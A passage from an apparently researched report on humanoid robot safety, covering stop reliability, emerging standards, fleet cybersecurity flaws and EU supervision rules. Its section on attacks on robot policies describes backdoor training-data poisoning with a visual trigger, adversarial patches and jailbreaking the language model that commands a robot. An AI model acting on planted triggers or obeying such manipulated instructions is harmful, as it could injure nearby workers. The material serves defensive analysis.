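That is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, well within the requirement for PL e. In the humanoid cell, a wireless message and the G1's balance software replace the two power switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that part, so the failure rate of the whole chain is unknown, however reliable the light curtain is. The software that receives the message also runs on an ordinary onboard computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues do not claim a rating for the complete cell.

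Sun and colleagues argue, less carefully, that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe moments meets the requirements of SIL 2. But for a function in frequent use, SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour. If a robot passes through several unsafe moments an hour, missing one in a hundred would exceed that limit by a factor of tens of thousands. The setting that recognised 99 percent of unsafe moments also rejected 38 percent of safe ones. Three of the Siemens researchers who worked on that study also co-wrote the later paper by Ding and colleagues, which concludes that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide evidence for certification.

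### When the connection drops

A safety controller can't rely on a stop message getting through, since the fault that creates the danger may also block the message. It therefore sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals. A timer on the robot, called a watchdog, restarts with each valid message and stops the robot if it runs out. A wireless emergency-stop pendant can work the same way, so that the robot stops if the pendant's battery dies.

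Safety protocols such as PROFIsafe add a sequence number and a checksum to each message so that the receiver can detect messages that are missing, repeated, late or damaged. Engineers call the network a "black channel" because the safety argument doesn't depend on its quality. Poor Wi-Fi causes unnecessary stops, but it shouldn't prevent the robot from stopping when it needs to.

A short watchdog time reduces the separation distance but causes more needless stops. The Siemens cell's watchdog time of 192 milliseconds is about five times the normal wireless delay and accounts for 0.4 metres of the separation distance at 2.1 metres a second. The cell had only one wireless access point, but a robot that crosses a warehouse has to switch between several, which adds delay. HMS Networks' *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a white paper from a company that sells industrial communication equipment, warns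 that with several hundred mobile machines on a network, safety messages may no longer arrive reliably. Makers also have to split or combine two safety circuits, a slow one for remote supervision, which can tolerate cycles of several hundred milliseconds, and a fast one on the vehicle for detecting pedestrians.

HMS Networks expects most mobile machines to shut down when they lose communication. A humanoid needs a controlled stop instead. Ding and colleagues cut the connection in four ways, such as switching off the access point and disconnecting an antenna, three times each. In all 12 trials, the G1 humanoid came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 percent.

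Not every lost connection calls for an immediate stop. A sensible design would distinguish between them roughly like this:

| Lost connection | Response |
|---|---|
| Cloud service | Continue with the stored policy and save recordings locally |
| Fleet manager | Finish the current movement, put down the load and wait clear of the aisle |
| Remote operator during teleoperation | Discard any commands still waiting and stop in a stable posture |
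| Safety controller or emergency-stop pendant | Start a protective stop as soon as the watchdog runs out |

If the wiring that carries commands to the robot's joints fails, the robot may be unable to balance, so barriers and distance are the main protection.

The robot must not start again by itself when the connection returns, since someone may have walked over to see what was wrong. In the Siemens cell, a person has to clear the area and confirm the restart on a control panel. If a failed access point stops 40 robots and each restart takes a minute, one person needs 40 minutes to restart them all. Robots that stand under power while they wait also drain their batteries. Digit 5's battery lasts 90 minutes, so a robot waiting for help should sit down long before the battery runs out.

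### ISO 10218 and the standard for balancing robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for its maker, while Part 2 covers the finished application and is mainly for the integrator. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more clearly, includes most of the earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and addresses cyberattacks that could make a robot unsafe.

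It offers two main ways to let people and moving robots share a space. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot continuously repeats the separation calculation and slows or stops as a person approaches. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only within limits for contact with different parts of the body. Both assume that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. Ding and colleagues conclude that existing methods can determine when a humanoid should stop but can't establish that it will stop safely.

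Other standards don't fill the gap. The British trade body MTA explained why in a 2025 notice inviting comments on the proposed new standard. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 on service robots doesn't apply to industry. (In the United States, the ANSI/A3 R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including their users' duties in Part 3.)

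ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and that work in places closed to the public. According to ISO, the draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. That would exclude a humanoid that somebody steers all the time, but not one that only occasionally needs an operator's help. The draft also excludes hazards from freezers, which are common in food warehouses, and from loads such as acids or the molten metal handled in foundries. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a site. Humanoids on a stable wheeled base will probably come under a parallel ISO draft for industrial mobile robots that don't need active balancing.

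ISO 25785-1 was still a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1* (ISS). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and committee consultation had begun. A committee draft normally has to pass at least one more international ballot before publication, so makers will probably have to design without the finished standard for much of 2027. The German standards body DIN has had a project to adopt it as a European standard since March 2026. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reported in December that international safety standards for humanoids were still in development. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, likewise found that standards lagged behind the technology.

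### China's humanoid standards

China has moved faster, although its first standards address a somewhat different problem. It has published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for the general framework, perception, planning, motion control and task performance. The sixth specifies a platform for testing robots in simulation. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) explains the standards with the help of E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing innovation centre that led drafting of the motion section.

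The best-known figure is a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. Beijing Daily also calls it a "safety red line", which suggests a stricter rule. The limit only modestly reduces the separation required, because the person accounts for most of the combined speed. If a robot slows from 1 metre a second to 0.5, the combined speed falls from 2.6 to 2.1, which shortens the required distance by only 19 percent if the stopping time stays the same. A better argument for the limit is that the collision energy from the robot's walking falls by three-quarters. To obey the limit, a robot also has to detect when people are near.

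Most of the other published figures describe how well a robot works:

- It updates its information about its own body at least 200 times a second.
- It calculates whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds, and preferably controls each joint within 1 millisecond.
- It can walk at 1 metre a second or more on flat ground without a load.
- It succeeds in at least 90 percent of attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm, and 85 percent for soft or fragile ones.
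- It should preferably be able to move loads of more than 15 kilograms to a set place.

E describes these figures as minimums. The fast updates help a robot keep its balance, but a robot could meet every target without any evidence of how often its protective stop fails. The 90 percent success rate for grasping would also be far too low for any function that protects people. The standards will help buyers compare robots, but they are not a substitute for ISO 25785-1.

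### Digit and NVIDIA's safety system

The Digit robots already at work have an emergency-stop button on the robot, another on a wireless pendant, a Category 1 stop and a safety controller, according to Agility's 2025 announcement on Business Wire. Automation World reports that the controller provides safety functions that meet PL d and that safety messages travel through the robot over a protected version of EtherCAT, an industrial network. A PL d rating for the stop command doesn't show that the robot will stay upright as it stops, which is one reason for the barriers.

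Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is supposed to share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers, a goal Agility calls "cooperative safety". Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, as saying that whether the robot moves aside, stops or sits down depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. However, Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

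Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, which makes safety equipment for mobile machines. The partnership covers a handheld stop pendant and sensors outside the robot, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). These sensors could warn Digit about someone behind a corner, but the robot's own detection still has to work when the warning doesn't arrive.

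Digit 5's detection system runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and its Halos safety software. NVIDIA calls the computer's safety island "SIL 3 capable", which means a designer can use it in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the chain is good enough, but it doesn't give the robot a SIL 3 rating. For example, NVIDIA's link between sensors and computer uses a SIL 2 protocol, so a person detector with a single camera channel would normally reach SIL 2 at best.

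| Element | Evidence so far | Still to show |
|---|---|---|
| Digit's current safety controller | Safety functions at PL d, according to Agility | That the robot stays upright during every stop |
| Digit 5's person detection | Agility's description and promotional video | Outside certification and results from working sites |
| IGX Thor's safety island | Designed for use up to SIL 3, according to NVIDIA | The rating of a complete robot function |
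| Halos Core, the basic safety software | Certified to automotive standards, according to NVIDIA | Certification as part of a particular robot |
| NVIDIA's trailer-loading system | Concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland | Certification of an installed system |

NVIDIA's system for external cameras discards reports that arrive too late, so that it never acts on old information. But a late report might be the one showing that a worker has just stepped into the loading area. Discarding it is safe only if the forklift's onboard protection comes back on whenever fresh reports stop arriving. NVIDIA's monitoring program is designed to detect lost connections and restore that protection, and an integrator should test that it does.

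Certified hardware also can't guarantee that an AI model recognises a person. PL and SIL failure rates mainly describe component faults, but a neural network can miss a kneeling worker even when every component works. If someone comes close to each robot once an hour, the detector could miss only one approach in a million to stay within the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million approaches without a miss. Adding a second, independent kind of sensor would make the system less dependent on the AI. Agility Robotics says it is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification in preparation for AI in safety functions, and wants makers to measure how often their models fail and keep monitoring them after delivery.

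Agility is using NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to prepare for final certification by an outside body. Before removing any barriers, an employer should ask for a certificate that covers the complete function, from detecting a person to reaching a stable standstill, for the loads, floors and walking speeds at its site.

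## How the fleet connection can be attacked and defended

Safety ratings such as PL d describe random faults. An attacker can cause a fault on purpose, in every robot at once and while people are close, so a failure rate measured in normal operation doesn't indicate how likely an attack is to hurt someone. A certified stop still protects people during an attack, as long as nothing sent over the network can switch it off.

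### Points of entry

| Point of entry | Possible physical harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's radios and ports | Somebody nearby takes over the robot and walks it into a worker | Radios off after setup, a login on every port |
| Update channel | Altered software removes speed limits across the fleet | Signed updates, released in stages |
| Cloud control service | False commands move many robots at once | A separate identity and narrow permissions for each robot |
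| Supervisor's console | An intruder steers a robot or shuts out the real supervisor | Least privilege, and a stop button that doesn't need the network |
| Training data | The policy moves dangerously when it sees a particular object | Provenance records, and safety limits outside the policy |
| Images and instructions | The robot grabs the wrong thing or freezes with a load in the air | Independent safety sensors, a fixed list of permitted tasks |

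Attackers are likely to target credentials, cloud services and update channels, according to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026). That makes sense, because an attacker can reach far more robots with one stolen account than over Bluetooth. Attackers may also start from equipment that nobody regards as part of the fleet. Sergey Sidorov and Haidar Kabibo showed how to attack warehouse barcode scanners and label printers, and warned that an attack on the warehouse management system can block the whole operation (summarised in Laskov's *Hacking warehouses by all means necessary*, 2026).

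On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of security flaws. Of its 255 records about robots, 65.5 percent describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Only 49.8 percent had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software. The group judged that about a third of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects. These percentages cover only flaws that somebody looked for and published, so they are weak evidence of how likely any particular robot is to be vulnerable.

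### The Unitree Bluetooth flaws

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth function that connects new Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. *CVE-2025-35027*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs as affected. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then search for others nearby and attack them by itself.

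According to the timeline in their advisory, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years. Nine days after publication, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October the researchers confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the vulnerability.

Olivier Laflamme's 2026 attack on the G1 EDU also starts over Bluetooth and works on firmware up to version 1.5.2. He tested it on two real robots in one room. If every compromised robot infected another every ten minutes, one compromised robot would become more than 100 in 70 minutes. A test on two robots can't show whether the attack would spread like that across a site with walls, long distances and mixed software versions.

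Paganini reports Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable the collision detection on this 90-pound robot. The same break-in would then give the attacker control of the robot and remove the protection against collisions, which is a strong argument for keeping safety functions on separate hardware. Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it himself.

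### Cases in industrial products

In May 2026 Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms designed to work near people, fixed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its arms. The flaw let anyone who could reach one of the arm's network services run commands on its computer without a password. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*.

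Universal Robots pointed out that an attack works only if the customer has switched the service on, and that its arms aren't meant to be reachable from the internet. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, said that factory networks are often "flat", with no internal barriers, so an intruder who gets in anywhere might reach a whole fleet. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reported no known public exploitation on 14 May.

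Rockwell Automation's *OTTO® Fleet Manager* (2026), published on 19 August, describes a milder weakness that the company found in its own fleet manager for OTTO warehouse robots. Versions up to 2.36.2 protected stored passwords too weakly, so someone who obtained an unencrypted backup could guess them more quickly. Version 2.36.3 corrects this and adds optional backup encryption. An intruder would have to steal a backup, crack a password and then reach the fleet manager, so Rockwell's rating of "medium" seems fair.

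The flaws in the Vision 60 are more worrying for human oversight. Ghost Robotics, an American company, makes this robot dog for armed forces and security teams. vuln.today's *Vision 60* dates the vulnerability records to 27 July 2026. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the real operator and block them from retaking control. In early December, INCIBE's advisory still listed no solution.

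Researchers demonstrated the Unitree attacks on working robots. The Universal Robots and OTTO advisories describe access to computers and passwords, and neither reports a test in which a robot moved dangerously.

Makers may soon have less time to fix such flaws, because attackers can use AI tools to search for them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in tests Anthropic published in December, the company's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when simply pointed at the code.

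### Attacks on the policy

An attacker can also make a robot misbehave without breaking into anything, by changing what its policy learns in training or receives as input. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks and divides them into those made during training and while the robot is working.

In a backdoor attack, somebody plants training examples that link a trigger to a harmful movement. The trigger may be an object in view or a particular position of the robot's joints. If p is the planted share of the data, then

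training loss = (1 − p) × loss on honest examples + p × loss on planted examples.

If the trigger is a yellow sticker that never appears in the honest examples, the policy can reduce both parts of the loss at once by copying the honest movements when there is no sticker and the planted ones when there is. A small p therefore gives little protection. The policy also passes every release test that doesn't include a yellow sticker.

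Robot makers often train on demonstrations from many sources. Li and colleagues describe one public collection of about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Provenance records help a maker remove a bad contributor's data, but only after someone notices a problem.

An attacker can interfere with a working robot without access to its training data. A printed patch in the camera's view can disrupt the robot's movements, a carefully worded instruction can get past the policy's restrictions, and a "freezing" attack makes the policy stop responding. In simulation, Taowen Wang and colleagues reduced success on some tasks to zero with a small coloured patch, and they also tried patches on a real arm. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania got a real Go2 to carry out harmful tasks by attacking the language model that gave it orders, rather than a vision-language-action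 policy.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated tabletop tasks, so it can't show how often a patch would work in a factory, where lighting and camera angles keep changing. Li and colleagues list defences that work in the physical world as an open problem. They also warn that a filter may be useless if it takes too long to check each movement. For now, it is more dependable to assume that somebody may fool the policy and to limit the robot's speed, force and reach with controls that are separate from it.

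### Signatures, identities and barriers

A signed update carries proof of who approved it. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the update, and signs it:

signature = sign(private key, hash of the update)

The robot checks the update's signature with a matching public key and installs the update only if the signature is valid. The public key can verify signatures but can't produce them, so an attacker who takes a robot apart and finds the key can't use it to sign a fake update.

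Encryption alone doesn't protect firmware updates from tampering. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes how Unitree encrypted its updates with key material that outsiders could obtain, so they could alter an update and a robot would still accept it. As of February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, although nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered package into the update process.

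A signature proves where an update came from but doesn't show that it is harmless. Every robot will accept a malicious update signed by an employee or by an intruder who has stolen the private key. Makers should keep the key in dedicated hardware and require two people to use it. Releasing updates in stages limits how many robots a bad one reaches. Robots may work for ten years or more, so they also need a secure way to change their signature method. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had told it of discoveries that seriously threaten encryption systems.

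Each robot should have its own identity, a secret key that proves to the cloud service which robot is connecting. The maker can then block a single stolen robot without disconnecting the rest. In June 2026, ToolsLib reported that Yarbo's garden robots and their users all shared the same cloud credentials, which anyone could extract from the company's phone app. These credentials gave access to telemetry from robots worldwide and may have let an attacker send commands.

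Giving each robot its own identity is not enough if that identity has too many permissions. Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had individual certificates, but a researcher who extracted one from a vacuum he owned could use it to control another vacuum. Shark corrected the permissions on its servers in July. A factory robot's identity should only let it report its own state and fetch its own updates.

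Network segmentation divides a site's network into zones and uses firewalls to allow only approved traffic between them. IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for industrial cybersecurity, calls the links between zones "conduits". A sensible plan puts the robots, the fleet manager, the safety controllers and the office computers in separate zones, and sends all remote access through one gateway. This prevents an infected label printer in another zone, for example, from contacting a robot directly.

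Firewalls don't stop robots from attacking each other over Bluetooth. After the 2025 disclosure, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put Unitree robots on isolated Wi-Fi and switch off Bluetooth, but told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." An employer shouldn't have to hack its own robots, so the purchase contract should require a supported way to turn off the radios.

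Least privilege means giving people only the access they need for the job. A remote operator freeing a stuck arm needs to steer one robot for a few minutes, so their account shouldn't be able to reach the other 39 robots, install software or change a speed limit. Its access should end when the request closes. The robot should also take commands from only one person at a time and show people on site who is in control, because one of the Vision 60 flaws let an intruder join a live session unnoticed.

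The last barrier is a rule that network commands may slow or stop a robot but never relax its protection. Changing a safety limit should require a physical key at the robot. NVIDIA's trailer-loading design departs from this rule because reports from external cameras can mute a forklift's onboard protection. An attacker who forged reports of an empty loading area could keep the protection muted while a worker was inside. Such a system has to verify the sender and age of every report, and a warehouse that doesn't need the muting is safer without it.

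### When security measures endanger people

Many computer systems lock an account for 15 minutes after several wrong passwords. On a robot console, such a lockout could stop a supervisor from halting a robot that is about to block an emergency exit. An attacker could also enter wrong passwords to keep the supervisor out. IEC 62443 therefore prohibits locking accounts that people need for essential functions, even temporarily.

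An emergency-stop button needs no login, though restarting the robot should require one. A remote stop is harder to secure, because without a check on the sender, anyone on the network could halt the fleet. Pairing each wireless pendant with its robots in advance lets the robots verify the sender without requiring a password during an emergency.

Engineers want to be able to roll back to an old policy that worked, but security staff want to block old software with known security flaws because an attacker could reinstall it. Makers can satisfy both by packaging the policy and the security software separately, so that only the policy can be rolled back.

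Cutting the network in response to an intrusion does little harm in an office, but in a robot fleet it could trigger dozens of protective stops at once and disconnect the people trying to help. CISA reminds companies to analyse the impact of defensive measures before deploying them. The plan for a robot site should bring the robots to a stable posture before disconnecting them, unless the attacker has already taken control.

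Security fixes can also conflict with certification. Changing a safety controller's software may require repeating safety tests, which leaves the vulnerability unpatched for weeks. During that time, the employer can isolate the controller's network or put the robots back behind barriers.

### European rules and IEC 62443

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require machines to be protected against accidental or deliberate corruption of their software or data. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify and protect the software and data on which safety compliance depends, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. A log of uploaded safety software versions must remain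 available for five years after each upload.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all connected products, including robots and their software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A robot maker that learns criminals are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, so it has no deadline until there is a fix. For a severe incident, such as a break-in at the update server, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

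These reports go to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public, but the maker must also inform affected users. The definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), narrows the duty by requiring reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. Laflamme's tests on robots with permission wouldn't count as active exploitation, however serious the flaw.

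The Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases and tell buyers when support ends. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from new features, which would let a factory install a security fix without accepting a new policy. Automatic installation is supposed to be the default for many products, but the Act's recitals exclude industrial settings where it could disrupt operations.

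IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and different parts address the maker, the integrator and the site owner. Its security levels describe the threat a system should withstand, from level 1 for accidental misuse to level 4 for a highly motivated group with extensive resources. These levels are not probabilities and can't be converted into a safety integrity level (SIL).

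### Restrictions by country of origin

On 28 July 2026 the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. Previously authorised models may still enter the country, and owners may keep using robots they already have. The rule applies to every foreign country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that it is widely understood to target China. China has roughly 85 percent of the humanoid market, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why* (2026), and Beijing called the ban protectionist.

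The security argument is that malign actors could use data from these robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the government cited actual security failures, including the 2025 Unitree flaw. Who controls the maker also matters, because a government that can compel a company to sign a harmful update doesn't need to find a flaw, and the update would pass every technical check on the robot.

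But a robot's origin is a poor guide to its security. The rule covers mobile robots over 4.4 pounds but excludes fixed industrial arms, so it wouldn't have covered the Danish arms with the 9.8-rated flaw. The Vision 60 is American, so a rule against foreign robots wouldn't cover it either. The rule also bars new humanoids from careful European makers by default, though older Chinese models with bad security records may stay on sale.

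The exemptions don't measure security well either. A robot is exempt from the ban if American components make up more than 65 percent of its value (70 percent from 2029), no matter who holds the key that signs its updates. The Department of War can also approve individual products, but K&L Gates interprets that process as aimed more at moving production to the United States than at auditing security.

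The ban could make existing robots less secure. They may receive software and security updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, but nothing guarantees updates after that. Hardware changes already need a separate waiver. The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40, which would leave American researchers with fewer machines to test for flaws.

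China will also control exports of certain advanced legged robots and their components and software from 29 December 2026, according to Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026). In November it blocked the Japanese investor SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of ABB Robotics. Wessling (2026), in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, reports that the authorities feared that robot data would go abroad and be used to train AI models there.

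An employer choosing a robot can ask which company holds the signing key, which country's courts can give that company orders, whether the robot works safely without the maker's servers, and how long the maker took to fix its last serious flaw. The answers to these questions matter more than where the robot was made.

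## What rules and assurance practice ask of supervisors

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require makers of new mobile robots sold in the EU to meet requirements for human supervision. Unlike the old directive, the regulation defines the supervisor's role, and its list of safety requirements, Annex III, sets out what the supervisor must be able to see and do. Workplace safety law covers the employer's choices, which include who supervises the robots, how many robots each person handles and who may stop work.

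### The supervisory function

Section 3.1.1 of Annex III contains the main definitions:

- Autonomous mobile machinery has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement.
- A supervisor is the person responsible for supervising such machinery.
- The supervisory function is remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.
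- A driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may guide it by remote control.

A humanoid that carries totes across a warehouse by itself fits the first definition. Because the surveillance is "non permanent", the Regulation allows supervision by exception. The definitions do not require the supervisor to hold any qualification, and they do not limit how many robots one person can supervise.

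Someone who takes over a robot by teleoperation probably becomes its driver while controlling it, and stricter rules then apply. The robot must stop automatically if the driver loses control, the robot detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

Section 3.2.4 requires a supervisory function "where relevant" but does not specify when that is. The function must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area. The robot must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention. This requirement is hard for current software to meet. Such software would not alert the supervisor to the tote left overhanging a shelf, for example.

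The supervisory function may allow a supervisor only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and safe state. The supervisor may not use it to tell the robot which of two brackets to pick or to draw a path for its hand. A maker that wants to offer such help will probably have to put it in a separate operating mode with its own protective measures.

These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and while the protective devices are operational. This condition makes sense for starting a robot, but it would let a broken camera disable the remote stop if it were applied literally to stopping. Other parts of Annex III require that nothing impede stopping, so a sensible maker will apply the condition only to the other two orders and keep the stop always available. A robot that stops automatically when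 its supervisor can no longer see it avoids the problem.

A robot must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. A robot supervised through its maker's cloud service therefore has to stop work when the cloud connection fails, whereas one supervised through a server at the site can carry on. In both cases, the loss of connection must not create a hazard. The rule applies to the supervisory function and not to the person supervising, so a working console with nobody at it would seem to comply.

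Section 3.3 requires the robot's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a supervisor's order. If a supervisor presses "start" while a packer is standing in front of the robot, the robot must still protect the packer. Autonomous machines must also work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Each remote control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine, which helps a supervisor who switches between 40 identical robots.

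Annex III also has ergonomic rules for operators, a group that very likely includes supervisors. Makers must minimise fatigue and psychological stress, including by avoiding machine-set work rates and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A console that needs someone to watch 60 video feeds all night would be hard to defend under this rule. De Koning interprets these changes as a shift towards operators' well-being and capacity to intervene, but adds that it remains unclear which standards a highly automated machine has to meet.

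### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act classifies AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A machine-learning model that detects people and triggers a robot's protective stop could qualify.

Until July 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to such detectors in machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Little of the Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery except the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the final provisions. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the following parts of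 the AI Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Article 17 | The maker's quality management |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatically generated logs |
| Article 72 | Monitoring the product after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

Article 14, on human oversight, must carry over because it belongs to Section 2, although Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) does not mention human oversight in its summary of the duties that must carry over. The article requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it in a safe state and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

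The list omits Article 26, which is in Section 3 and covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Article 26 no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect it. The acts would also be an awkward place for deployers' duties, because they amend requirements for designing and building machines.

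Fleet-management software that ranks human packers by speed stays under the AI Act's own high-risk rules, so from 2 December 2027 Article 26 will explicitly require the employer to appoint a competent overseer for it. The Act will impose no such explicit duty on the employer for the AI that keeps a robot from walking into those packers.

The Act's training duty doesn't fill the gap. Under the new Article 4, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. Read literally, the amended Act applies even this duty to the robot's ordinary policy only, and not to its high-risk person detector.

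### What employers still owe their supervisors

EU workplace safety law applies whether or not a robot contains AI. It consists of directives, which each member state turns into national law. The Machinery Regulation lets states protect workers who use machines, as long as they don't require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation.

The framework directive of 1989 requires employers to assess risks, consult workers about new technology, and train them when new equipment arrives or their job changes. The training must be free to workers and take place during working hours. The work equipment directive of 2009 also requires employers to give workers understandable information about foreseeable abnormal situations, which for a robot supervisor would include frozen video and a whole fleet stopping at once. A 1990 directive on screen work requires employers to interrupt daily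 work at a display with breaks or changes of activity.

The omission of Article 26 therefore matters less than it first appears to. An employer who puts an untrained person in charge of 40 robots is very likely breaking safety law already. Article 26 would also have explicitly required that the overseer have authority, and the older law is weakest on this point. The framework directive protects workers who take reasonable steps against serious and imminent danger when they can't reach their superior. A supervisor who halts 12 robots because of a doubtful camera image, and turns out to be wrong, may not be able to rely on that protection.

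If remote staff work for a company outside the EU, their own country's law governs their training and breaks. The employer at the warehouse still has to protect the people on its floor, so its contract with the remote company should set the training and break standards that the law doesn't.

### The dispute over the change

Industry mainly argues that makers faced two assessments of the same machine. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026). VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, argues in Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that machine safety is already strictly regulated and that simplification needn't create loopholes.

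The saving is probably overstated. Quality management, documentation and monitoring are all due to return through the delegated acts, so makers will still have to pay for them. They avoid only a second, separate assessment, which is valuable for a small company. The figure is also an upper estimate from an association that had lobbied for the change.

Unions object to losing rules that would have applied automatically. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, calls the move a dangerous turning point and expects fragmented enforcement. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in Social Europe by Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise the driver's colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether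 the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy such systems.

Their complaint about a gap until August 2028 needs some qualification, because the same regulation also postponed the high-risk rules to that date for AI in other products, such as lifts and toys. If the delegated acts arrive on time, moving machinery to Section B causes no extra delay.

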